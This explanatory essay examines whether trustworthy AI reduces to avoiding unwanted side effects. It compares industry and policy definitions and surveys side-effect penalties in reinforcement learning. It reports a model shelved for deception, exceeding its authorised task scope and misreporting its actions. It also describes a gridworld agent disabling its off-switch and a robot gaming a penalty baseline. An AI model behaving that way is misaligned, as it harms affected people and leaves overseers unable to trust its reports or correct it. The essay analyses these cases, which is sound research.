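# Trustworthy AI: whether avoiding unwanted side effects is enough, and what the human factor adds

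## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. Companies, engineers and governments have defined it in many ways. Many of these definitions require only what an engineer can test, namely that the system does its task reliably and causes no unwanted side effects. Others add a human factor, so that it also matters whether the people affected accept the system, whether someone exercises judgement over its output, and whether the people who chose to use it had the right to do so. An organisation that holds the first view can settle the matter with tests before release, while one that holds the second also has to deal with the public.

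A hypothetical city that pays a housing benefit buys software to detect fraud. The software compares each application with records the city already holds and computes a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the application, a caseworker investigates, and the city withholds payment until the investigation ends. Similar software exists in the United States and the Netherlands.

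### Trust and reliance

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, under uncertainty and in some respect. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which adds that the willingness holds whether or not the trusting person can monitor or control the other party. Something of value has to be at stake. For example, an applicant who sends the city her bank statements and rental contract could get her money late, or be accused of fraud instead.

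Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trust, which a person or thing has or lacks whether or not anyone trusts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can occur without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) recounts the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. Conversely, patients might doubt a fully qualified psychiatrist because of her race. She would deserve their trust without getting it, and further training would not help, because the error is theirs. More trust is therefore not always better. If a publicity campaign persuades applicants to trust a bad screening system, they are worse off than when they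 were suspicious of it.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. If an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. People can also merely rely on each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. You can rely on eating the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment and owes you no apology if there are none one day. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment, though they disagree about what that factor is and whether a machine could ever supply it.

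Engineers measure the thinner notion as reliability. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) cites a textbook definition of reliability as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time interval. The figure depends heavily on how the required function is defined. If the function is to return a score for every application within a minute, the city's system could have a reliability of 0.999 over a year even if its scores were worthless. If the function is to flag fraudulent applications and no others, the figure will be lower and much harder to obtain, because the city never learns about most of the fraud it misses.

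People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as the lack of viable alternatives that Singh and Mayer mention in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. A tenant who cannot pay the rent has only one city to apply to, so a steady flow of applications is very weak evidence of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues describe a superior who always punishes people who bring bad news. His staff can predict this perfectly, so they keep bad news to themselves. A screening system that wrongly flagged every self-employed applicant would be just as predictable.

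### Trustworthy for whom, and with regard to what

Hardly anyone trusts another person with everything. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers write this as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. Trustworthiness can take the same form, "B is trustworthy for A with regard to x". Chen adds a fourth place to the trust relation for the goal that makes the action desirable, but three are enough for most purposes.

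Let B be the city's screening system. The same software may well be trustworthy for the city treasurer with regard to catching forged payslips, but not for a taxi driver with an irregular income with regard to leaving honest claims alone, if sudden jumps in income raise the score. Someone who says only that the system is trustworthy hasn't specified for whom or with regard to what, and two people who assume different answers can argue without contradicting each other.

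Trustworthiness is still not a matter of opinion. A statistician can check whether the system delays honest claims from people with irregular earnings, and the answer would be the same even if every applicant believed the opposite. The letter A only marks whose interests are at stake. A good screening system is bad for an applicant who forged his payslips, but few people would count that against the system. Presumably, then, only the expectations that A is entitled to have matter. But deciding who is entitled to expect what requires a judgement that no measurement of the software can provide.

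### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of the qualities that justify trust, one of them ten items long, and found that three characteristics covered most of what the lists contained. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

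Mayer and colleagues' main example is an employee looking for a mentor. A highly skilled candidate with a spotless reputation might have no particular attachment to the employee, and so might use the employee's admission of a mistake to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor with little ability could seriously damage the employee's career. A perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can therefore undermine trust. Each is a matter of degree, though, and Mayer and colleagues left open how low one can fall before trust fails.

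Their model covers perceived qualities because it is meant to explain why people trust. Alemi's patients would probably have rated her ability highly. Whether trust is justified depends on the trustee's actual qualities under the same three headings.

Benevolence is hard to apply to software because a program, such as one that scores transactions for fraud, has no goodwill towards anyone. In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?*, Nickel and colleagues (2010) concluded that a notion of trustworthiness based on motives does not straightforwardly apply to technology. Singh and Mayer avoid this problem by assessing the AI together with the organisation that uses it. Benevolence then depends on how well the two together take people's interests into account, and integrity on how well they respect social and legal norms. They imagine a bank whose system favours married applicants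 for mortgages. A married couple who object to discrimination against single people could find the bank benevolent towards them but low in integrity.

In the city's case, ability covers how much fraud the system finds and how many honest claims it leaves alone. Benevolence might show in whether the city keeps paying the rent during an investigation, and integrity in whether it uses only the records the law allows. Benevolence and integrity lie mostly outside the software, so an engineer could halve the error rate without changing either.

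### The reduction claim and the human factor

The reduction claim, a precise version of the simpler of the two views from the beginning, is that an AI system is trustworthy if and only if it does its task without unwanted side effects. A side effect is a change that results from carrying out a task and was not part of the stated goal. It is unwanted if someone with a stake in it objects. The city's stated goal is to find fraudulent applications. If honest tenants wait longer for their money, or people in need stop applying because they fear being accused, those are side effects, and many people would object to them.

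Write T for "the system is trustworthy", D for "it does its task" and U for "it has unwanted side effects". The claim is then that T holds exactly when D holds and U does not. That everyone expects a trustworthy system to do its task is hardly in dispute, which leaves two halves to examine:

- Avoiding unwanted side effects is necessary. If T, then not U. A single system that deserved trust in spite of an unwanted side effect would refute this half.
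- Avoiding them is sufficient, together with doing the task. If D and not U, then T. To refute this half, one needs a system that does its task, has no unwanted side effects, and still does not deserve trust.

Either half of the claim can hold without the other. The claim also doesn't explicitly mention A, the person for whom the system is trustworthy, although the word "unwanted" can implicitly include A, since an effect is unwanted only if somebody objects to it.

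Those who add a human factor deny the second half, but they add different things. Some mean social acceptance, which is people's tolerance or approval of a technology, or acceptability, which is whether they ought to tolerate or approve of it. *Trust in technology* notes that both concepts are well established in technology assessment. Some mean human judgement in use, where a person can understand, check, correct or stop the system. Some mean public legitimacy, which is the rightful standing of those who decide to use the system and of their decision procedure.

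### What each group would want to know

The city's engineers would start with the system's ability. *AI Mismatches* (2025) examined Fraud Detect, a commercial product that uses administrative data, social media, credit reports and housing records to approve, deny or quarantine benefit applications according to the likelihood of fraud. The paper's checks cover data quality, what the model cannot observe, expected performance, the consequences of errors, and differences in performance between groups. The engineers would want to know all of this about their own system, as well as how common fraud is. If 200 of 10,000 applications were fraudulent, and the system flagged 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it would flag 180 fraudulent applications and 490 honest ones. Because fraud is rare in this example, almost three in four flagged applications would be honest.

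A caseworker needs that last figure most, because she has to decide what a flag means for the case in front of her. She would also want to know why the system flagged it, whether she may clear the applicant herself, and who takes the blame if she is wrong. Some of this information can be made public. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a tool that Dutch municipal caseworkers use to determine welfare eligibility. Its entry in the national algorithm register lists the datasets, the legal articles that the tool implements, the complaints procedure and the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. Caseworkers with heavy workloads may still not have time to use that discretion.

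Applicants would ask which records the city looks at, how long a flag delays the payment, and how to contest it. They may not prefer dealing with human officials. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for food benefits in the United States and been rejected at least once. Hostile caseworkers had made some applicants feel like criminals, and participants expected to speak more freely to a chatbot. That chatbot explained rules and did not look for fraud, so the finding may not apply to the city's system. A more relevant finding is that participants often preferred either the chatbot or the caseworker without clear evidence, so Jo and colleagues recommended that agencies publish performance figures for both.

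Voters pay for the benefit, and most of them will never claim it. They would want to know how much fraud the system prevents and at what cost, who authorised it, under what law, and how to get rid of it if it goes wrong. We should not assume that they can speak for the applicants. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 2,449 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to choose between public servants and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). On average, American respondents would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and British respondents 5. But benefit claimants scored the program lower than non-claimants did, by a modest 5.9 points in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. A more troubling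 finding is that British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to choose the program by 4.2 points, even when offered money for a correct guess, while claimants guessed non-claimants' answers about right.

One condition in the British survey is directly relevant to the reduction claim. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servants, the average answer was still 45.4, slightly in favor of the public servants. Respondents seem to have cared about something besides speed and errors, although their preference for people is not in itself a reason to think the program doesn't deserve trust.

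For voters, the question of legal authority can decide whether a system stays in use. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the court based its ruling on the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. A lower error rate alone would not have satisfied that right.

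## Definitions of trustworthy AI in business, engineering and policy

Computer scientists defined trustworthy systems long before anyone spoke of trustworthy AI, and many current definitions build on theirs.

### Trustworthy computing

In 1999 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report on networked systems such as the telephone network and the internet. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, credits the report with laying the foundations of trustworthy computing. According to the report's definition, as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, a trustworthy system "does what is required" and "does not do other things" despite environmental disruption, hostile attacks, and errors by users and operators. In September 1997, for example, AT&T's toll-free telephone service failed for 90 minutes after an employee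 loaded incorrect data into a processor. By the Council's definition, the network was at fault as well as the employee, because a trustworthy network would have kept working despite the mistake.

This definition is close to the reduction claim but differs from it in two ways. The Council's wording excludes all other behaviour, including behaviour that nobody minds. It also concerns only what the system does, while a side effect is a change that results from that behaviour. The hypothetical city's screening software could do exactly what its specification requires and nothing else, flagging every application above a threshold, and honest tenants would still get their money late. The software could therefore satisfy the Council's definition and still have an unwanted side effect.

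The report's glossary has a second definition, which starts from "assurance that a system deserves to be trusted". Assurance requires evidence, so a system that works perfectly but that nobody has examined would not qualify. The glossary adds that trustworthy systems reinforce the belief that they will continue to behave as expected. This mixes trustworthiness with trust, because a sound system with a terrible reputation may not reinforce anyone's belief that it will behave as expected.

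Researchers in dependable computing, a neighbouring field, define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and they distinguish reliability from safety. A lift that stops at the nearest floor whenever a sensor fails may be very unreliable but quite safe. Similarly, fraud-screening software that never flagged anyone wouldn't delay any payments, but it wouldn't find any fraud either. Doing the task and avoiding harm are therefore separate requirements, and a definition that mentions only one is incomplete.

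### Microsoft and the "social infrastructure"

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in a memo that trustworthy computing mattered more than any other part of their work. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published, Craig Mundie, one of the company's chief technical officers, described the goal as computing that is "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services or telephony".

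Mundie also wrote a white paper on the subject for that month's World Economic Forum, and Salon's *Anti-Trustworthy computing* (2002) quotes several sentences from it. A blog post, *trustworthy computing* (2012), reproduces the same sentences along with the remark that making something trustworthy "requires a social infrastructure as well as solid engineering". According to the post, all systems fail sometimes, and legal and commercial practices can compensate for that. Its main example is electricity, which many people feared in the 1880s. By the early 20th century, marketing campaigns and standards marks such as that of Underwriters' Laboratories had calmed consumers, and the technology had become safe enough, though still not wholly safe. The social infrastructure here is a narrow form of the human factor, consisting of institutions that limit the damage from failures and reassure buyers.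 The passage does not make trustworthiness depend on whether the public wanted the technology or had a say in it.

Microsoft organised its programme around four "pillars": security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. In *Trustworthy Computing*, Mundie (2002) described the first three as largely technical. Business integrity covered the company's processes, culture and openness with customers. It is a property of the company rather than the software, and resembles the integrity that Mayer and colleagues counted among the grounds for trust.

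Most of the effort Mundie reported went into security. Microsoft stopped developing Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review their code, at a cost of roughly $100 million. As its example of business integrity, Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at (Almost) One Year* (2002) reports that customers could register Windows XP without giving personal information, and that outside auditors had confirmed this by reviewing the code. This is a real achievement, but arguably belongs under privacy. Even a definition with a non-technical pillar can become a list of things engineers can inspect.

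Salon made a different objection, arguing that the initiative was as much about controlling intellectual property as about safety, because film studios wanted computers that would prevent people from copying films. A studio could trust such a computer with its films if it reliably blocked copying, but the owner who had paid for the computer might consider the blocking an unwanted effect. The four pillars don't specify whether the computer should serve the studio or the owner.

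According to Wing, by 2020 "trustworthy" had come to cover six properties of computing systems: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. Her test for safety is "Does the system do no harm?" For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical use, and leaves the list open. As evidence, she prefers formal verification, which proves that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. But she concedes that nobody has yet formalised some of the properties, such as transparency and ethics, and that doing so may not be possible, so a proof can support only part of her definition.

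### Definitions with harm avoidance at their core

Many sources center their definitions of trustworthy AI on avoiding harm, but few reduce it entirely to avoiding unwanted side effects. Some come very close in their opening sentence, then add further requirements.

The survey *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines trustworthy AI as systems that "bring benefits and convenience to people with no threat or risk of harm". No useful system could meet this definition if it is taken literally. Even software that delayed one honest housing claim in a million would carry a risk of harm. The definition makes more sense as an ideal that systems can approach, but then it needs a threshold, which it doesn't include.

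Liu and colleagues then divide the definition into three perspectives. From a technical perspective, a system should be accurate, robust and explainable. From a user's perspective, it should be available, easy to use, safe and private, and people should be able to withdraw its decision-making power at any time. From a social perspective, it should be lawful, ethical, fair, accountable and environmentally friendly. This definition requires much more than avoiding harm. For example, a system that made excellent decisions would still fail to meet it if people couldn't switch it off, even if they never had reason to.

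The main part of the survey is narrower still, covering six dimensions, from robustness to environmental well-being, and leaving human agency and oversight for future work. Liu and colleagues consider oversight just as important, but they found few computational methods for it. This is reasonable for a survey of computational methods, but an engineer could apply every method in it and still build a system whose decision-making power nobody can revoke.

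Company definitions tend to be shorter. In a product announcement, Microsoft (2024) described trustworthy AI as AI that is secure, safe and private. This definition omits reliability and business integrity, two of the four pillars of 2002. It also doesn't require the system to be good at its task, so a program that did nothing would qualify. Microsoft presumably took usefulness for granted.

IBM's *What is trustworthy AI?* (Gomstyn, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) defines trustworthy AI as systems that are "explainable, fair, interpretable, robust, transparent, safe and secure". It also lists reliability and accountability among the common principles. It is mostly about reducing risk, but one of its examples shows why avoiding harm differs from avoiding side effects. An AI model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had performed well in training but missed the condition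 in more than two-thirds of hospital patients. A missed diagnosis can kill a patient, but if a doctor relied on the model, the harm would come from its failure at its task rather than from a side effect. In the terms of the reduction claim, the model fails on D, whatever the answer on U.

Gomstyn and colleagues also describe trustworthy AI as AI that establishes trust with its users. Like the Council's glossary, this confuses trust with trustworthiness, since users might trust a sepsis model that is persuasive but inaccurate.

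### Definitions that depend on what counts as harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, so performing the task well is a requirement in its own right. NIST accepts that the characteristics can conflict and that choosing how to measure them takes human judgement, though this is the judgement of the people who assess a system, not necessarily of a caseworker who uses it.

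NIST's notion of harm is very broad. In Gomstyn and colleagues' summary, it includes damage to people's civil liberties, economic opportunity and democratic participation, as well as harm to organisations and ecosystems. Suppose the city introduced its screening system in secret, and that it made no errors and delayed nobody's payment. The system is harmless if only physical and financial damage counts as harm. But if losing the chance to debate the system also counts, the secrecy itself is a harm, and a rule against harm already covers part of what others call legitimacy. A defender of the reduction claim can always make it more plausible by widening the notion of harm, but then engineers can no longer test for every kind of harm before release.

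A 2020 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines trustworthiness in AI as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Which characteristics are relevant depends on the context and the product. The definition doesn't mention harm, on the assumption that stakeholders will generally expect to avoid it.

What the ISO/IEC definition requires of the city depends on who the stakeholders are. If they are the treasurer and the software supplier, it may come down to accuracy and cost. If they include applicants, it may also require quick appeals, and if they include voters who expect to be consulted, a consultation. As with the applicant who forged his payslips, somebody also has to decide which expectations should count. The second part of the definition then limits these to expectations that can be verified. Checking whether scores arrive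 within a minute is easy, but checking whether a consultation was fair takes more argument. An organisation in a hurry could satisfy the easily verified expectations first and never get to the others.

### The European guidelines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. The two versions define trustworthy AI differently.

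In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components. It should have an "ethical purpose", which meant respecting fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. It should also be technically robust and reliable, because a lack of technological mastery can cause harm even when intentions are good. The final text says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, "both from a technical and social perspective". Each of these three components is necessary but not sufficient.

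The draft definition was already social as well as technical. Its ten requirements included respect for human autonomy and human oversight of autonomous systems. A harmless and reliable system that violated someone's fundamental rights would have failed under either version. The final text did change the meaning of robustness, which the draft had confined to technical matters.

Even then, the social perspective is fairly modest. The guidelines explain it as due consideration of the context and environment in which a system operates, and justify it with the same concern about unintentional harm. For the city, social robustness might mean taking into account that seasonal workers have irregular incomes, or that some tenants cannot get through a month without the benefit. It would not necessarily require applicants or voters to approve of the system.

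The guidelines' other demands come from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements based on them:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about a system and intervene in what it does.
- Technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan.
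- Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand its decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
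- Accountability: auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress when something goes wrong.

Prevention of harm is thus one of four principles. The draft also listed beneficence, or doing good, as a separate principle, but the final version does not. Under the fairness requirement, the group advises developers to consult the people a system may affect. This advice is the closest the guidelines come to requiring social acceptance, but an organisation could hold a consultation, hear mostly objections, and still go ahead.

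Unlike the guidelines, the EU AI Act is binding. It cites them but also uses the concept of acceptable risk, so it does not require the complete absence of harm either.

### Adding acceptance

Deloitte's *AI and ethics* defines a successful AI solution as one that works effectively and is also "accepted, approved, and ultimately trusted by the people it touches". This idea of public acceptance comes from mining, where a "social license" is a local community's continuing approval of a project. In New South Wales, three friends who saw a gas drilling rig on a neighbour's land helped to start a protest movement. The companies had legal permission to drill, but it did not protect them from the opposition. The state government suspended gas exploration licences in the area in 2014 and bought one back the following year.

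This defines success, not trustworthiness. A project may fail because people reject a system that deserves their trust. A company that seeks acceptance only to avoid the cost of protests would have little reason to care about people too few or too poor to protest. The gas case alone therefore does not refute the reduction claim.

Deloitte's stronger point is that standards of fairness can conflict. The developers of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, tried to treat individuals equally and to minimise incorrect predictions for the greatest number of people. The program does badly by a standard of equal outcomes, because its errors fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. Improving it by one standard can make it worse by the other. People who agree that a system should be fair and avoid harm may therefore still disagree about whether COMPAS meets those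 requirements. If so, someone must choose a standard before engineers can test for unwanted effects, and the reduction claim does not specify who should choose it.

Academic research on AI ethics has not solved this problem. A 2025 scoping review of papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences in the field, found that work on trustworthiness emphasised technical properties such as robustness and fairness over a system's social setting. The review also described trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. The company definitions above make this plausible, since Microsoft and IBM sell AI and both define trustworthiness mainly by properties of the product.

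### A release decision: GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also reveal their criteria when they decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had intended the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human assistance. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, so lack of ability does not seem to have been the problem.

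Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved a new model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

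The scope criterion is nearly the same as the Council's "does not do other things". Suppose the city replaced its screening software with such a model, and the model wrote to an applicant's employer to check her income. This might help detect fraud, but nobody had authorised it, and the applicant could lose her job over it. That would be an unwanted side effect in the ordinary sense.

Honest reporting is harder to classify. If the model then told the caseworker that it had consulted only the city's records, one could call her false belief another unwanted side effect, but the false report would also prevent her from discovering the letter, apologising to the applicant, or stopping the model from writing more letters. Engineers who used the model's own reports to count side effects would undercount them. Honesty supports both human oversight and the evidence for any claim of trustworthiness,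 so treating a lie as just another side effect understates the damage.

OpenAI's standard was also a matter of degree, whereas the reduction claim is all or nothing. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the reported comparison was with an earlier model that presumably wasn't perfect either. OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and made the decision by itself, and none of the reported criteria concerned public acceptance or who was entitled to decide.

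### The definitions compared

The table classifies each definition by what it and its accompanying detailed principles explicitly require. "Partly" means that the definition covers only a limited form of the requirement, and "if expected" means that the requirement depends on what stakeholders expect. No definition fully requires legitimacy. Several require a system to be lawful, but an organisation can often lawfully introduce a system without asking the people it affects.

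| Definition | Task performance | Harm avoidance | Evidence | Acceptance | Human judgement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust in Cyberspace*, 1999 | Yes | Partly: no other behaviour | Yes | Partly: reinforces belief | No | No |
| Mundie, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: customer confidence | No | No |
| EU draft, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: lawful |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: consultation advised | Yes | Partly: lawful |
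| Wing, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: explanations | No |
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | If expected | If expected | Yes | If expected | If expected | If expected |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: lawful |
| NIST, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: explanations | No |
| Gomstyn and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly: monitoring | No | Partly: explanations | No |
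| Microsoft, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deloitte, on success | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly: joint decisions |

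## Unwanted side effects

Testing the reduction claim requires a definition of "unwanted side effect." Researchers in automated planning and machine learning have defined the term precisely enough to build it into software, but people still have to make several of the decisions the definition depends on.

### What a side effect is and why it happens

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define side effects in nearly the same way as the reduction claim, as changes that a plan causes but its goal doesn't explicitly prescribe. They specify, however, that the changes must happen in the real world, not just in the system's model of it, so a plan can have side effects that the system can't predict. If the goal mentions only an omelette, the broken eggs are a side effect, but hardly anyone would object to them.

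In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) study only undesired side effects, which they call negative side effects. They exclude system failures and deliberate attacks. If a hacker altered the city's records so that the screening software flagged honest tenants, their study would not cover the resulting delays, even though the tenants would mind them just as much.

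They attribute such effects to the incomplete model of its surroundings that every system works from. Designers include the details that matter for the task and leave out those they consider irrelevant or never think of. If a self-driving car's objective is to minimise travel time, its best option is to drive fast through a puddle, because its calculation leaves out the pedestrian who gets soaked. More testing helps only if the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

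A reasonable objective can still have unwanted side effects. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The cars were meant to avoid hitting obstacles, but their software didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers later added it.

Klassen and colleagues list further reasons why goals are incomplete. The person who sets the goal may misunderstand what a term in the model covers, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small", or the model may have no term for the effect at all. An untrained user may also expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would. This last reason matters more now that people instruct AI systems in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

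The city's screening software has the same kind of gap. Its model contains incomes, addresses and a threshold, but not the date a tenant's rent is due.

### Seven ways in which side effects differ

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. The table applies them to the city.

| Property | Range | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A payment arrives a day late, or a tenant loses her home |
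| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | The city can pay withheld money later, but may not be able to undo an eviction |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | The city could avoid delays by paying during investigations |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Delays may be rare overall but common among seasonal workers |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | Every flag stops a payment, but only some lead to rent arrears |
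| Observability | Full, partial or none | The software has no data on people who were too afraid to apply |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A delayed payment does not stop the software from finding fraud |

Side effects that do not interfere with the task are especially hard to find at the design stage, because tests of task performance will not reveal them. Even a system that can detect an effect may not be able to classify it as bad. For example, a robot's camera may register a scratch the robot has just made on a wall, while nothing in the robot's model marks scratches as undesirable. To collect unforeseen cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues started a public repository of side effects reported from deployed systems, described on Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page.

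The reduction claim is all or nothing, so any unwanted side effect disqualifies a system, whether the effect is a payment delayed by a day or a person made homeless. Engineers instead try to keep side effects small relative to the value of the task, which requires a way to measure those effects.

### Penalties and the choice of a baseline

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions collect the most reward, a number that designers assign to progress on the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for side effects, so that at each step the program receives

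r − b · d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and b is a weight that the designers choose. With a suitable b, a robot walks around a vase, because breaking it would cost more than the few seconds saved, but still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it.

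We need a baseline because only changes that the plan caused count as side effects, and identifying them requires knowing what would have happened without the plan. The world also changes for other reasons, so the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the robot started, can lead the robot to interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

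Designers can avoid this by using the world as it would be if the robot had never acted as the baseline. The customer then gets the sushi, but this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and the robot is penalized for it at every later step. The robot's best strategy is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

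A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one with the action and one without it, and in both the robot does nothing afterwards. This works only if the system can predict both futures, and side effects often arise because its model leaves something out.

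The choice of baseline matters outside simulations too. Suppose tenants would receive their money in two weeks if nobody checked for fraud. Before the city bought its screening software, caseworkers checked everyone by hand, and tenants waited six weeks. A flagged tenant now waits five. The software delays her payment by three weeks compared with no checks, but she gets it a week sooner than under the old procedure. The city and the tenant could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the software has an unwanted side effect.

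### Attainable utility preservation

The designers also have to define d, the distance from the baseline. If d depends only on whether the robot can still restore the baseline, it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues instead define d as relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the robot can reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one.

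Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts from a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

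penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ, like b, is a weight. To take a small example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action would change these values to 4 and 11. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, the scale is 20, and with λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent loses about 0.23 of its reward.

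The formula also penalises gains, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this.

The auxiliary goals do not need to describe what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their simulations. Presumably this works because breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve. But the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its off-switch in one test, because the formula did not fully count the delayed effect. The weight λ also has to be set correctly. Finishing the task earned 1 and ended every auxiliary goal, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

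These experiments took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids of squares. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but concluded that important challenges remained. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described such measures as hard to apply beyond simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, which it cannot fully do in an open environment.

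### A box, a rug and a number

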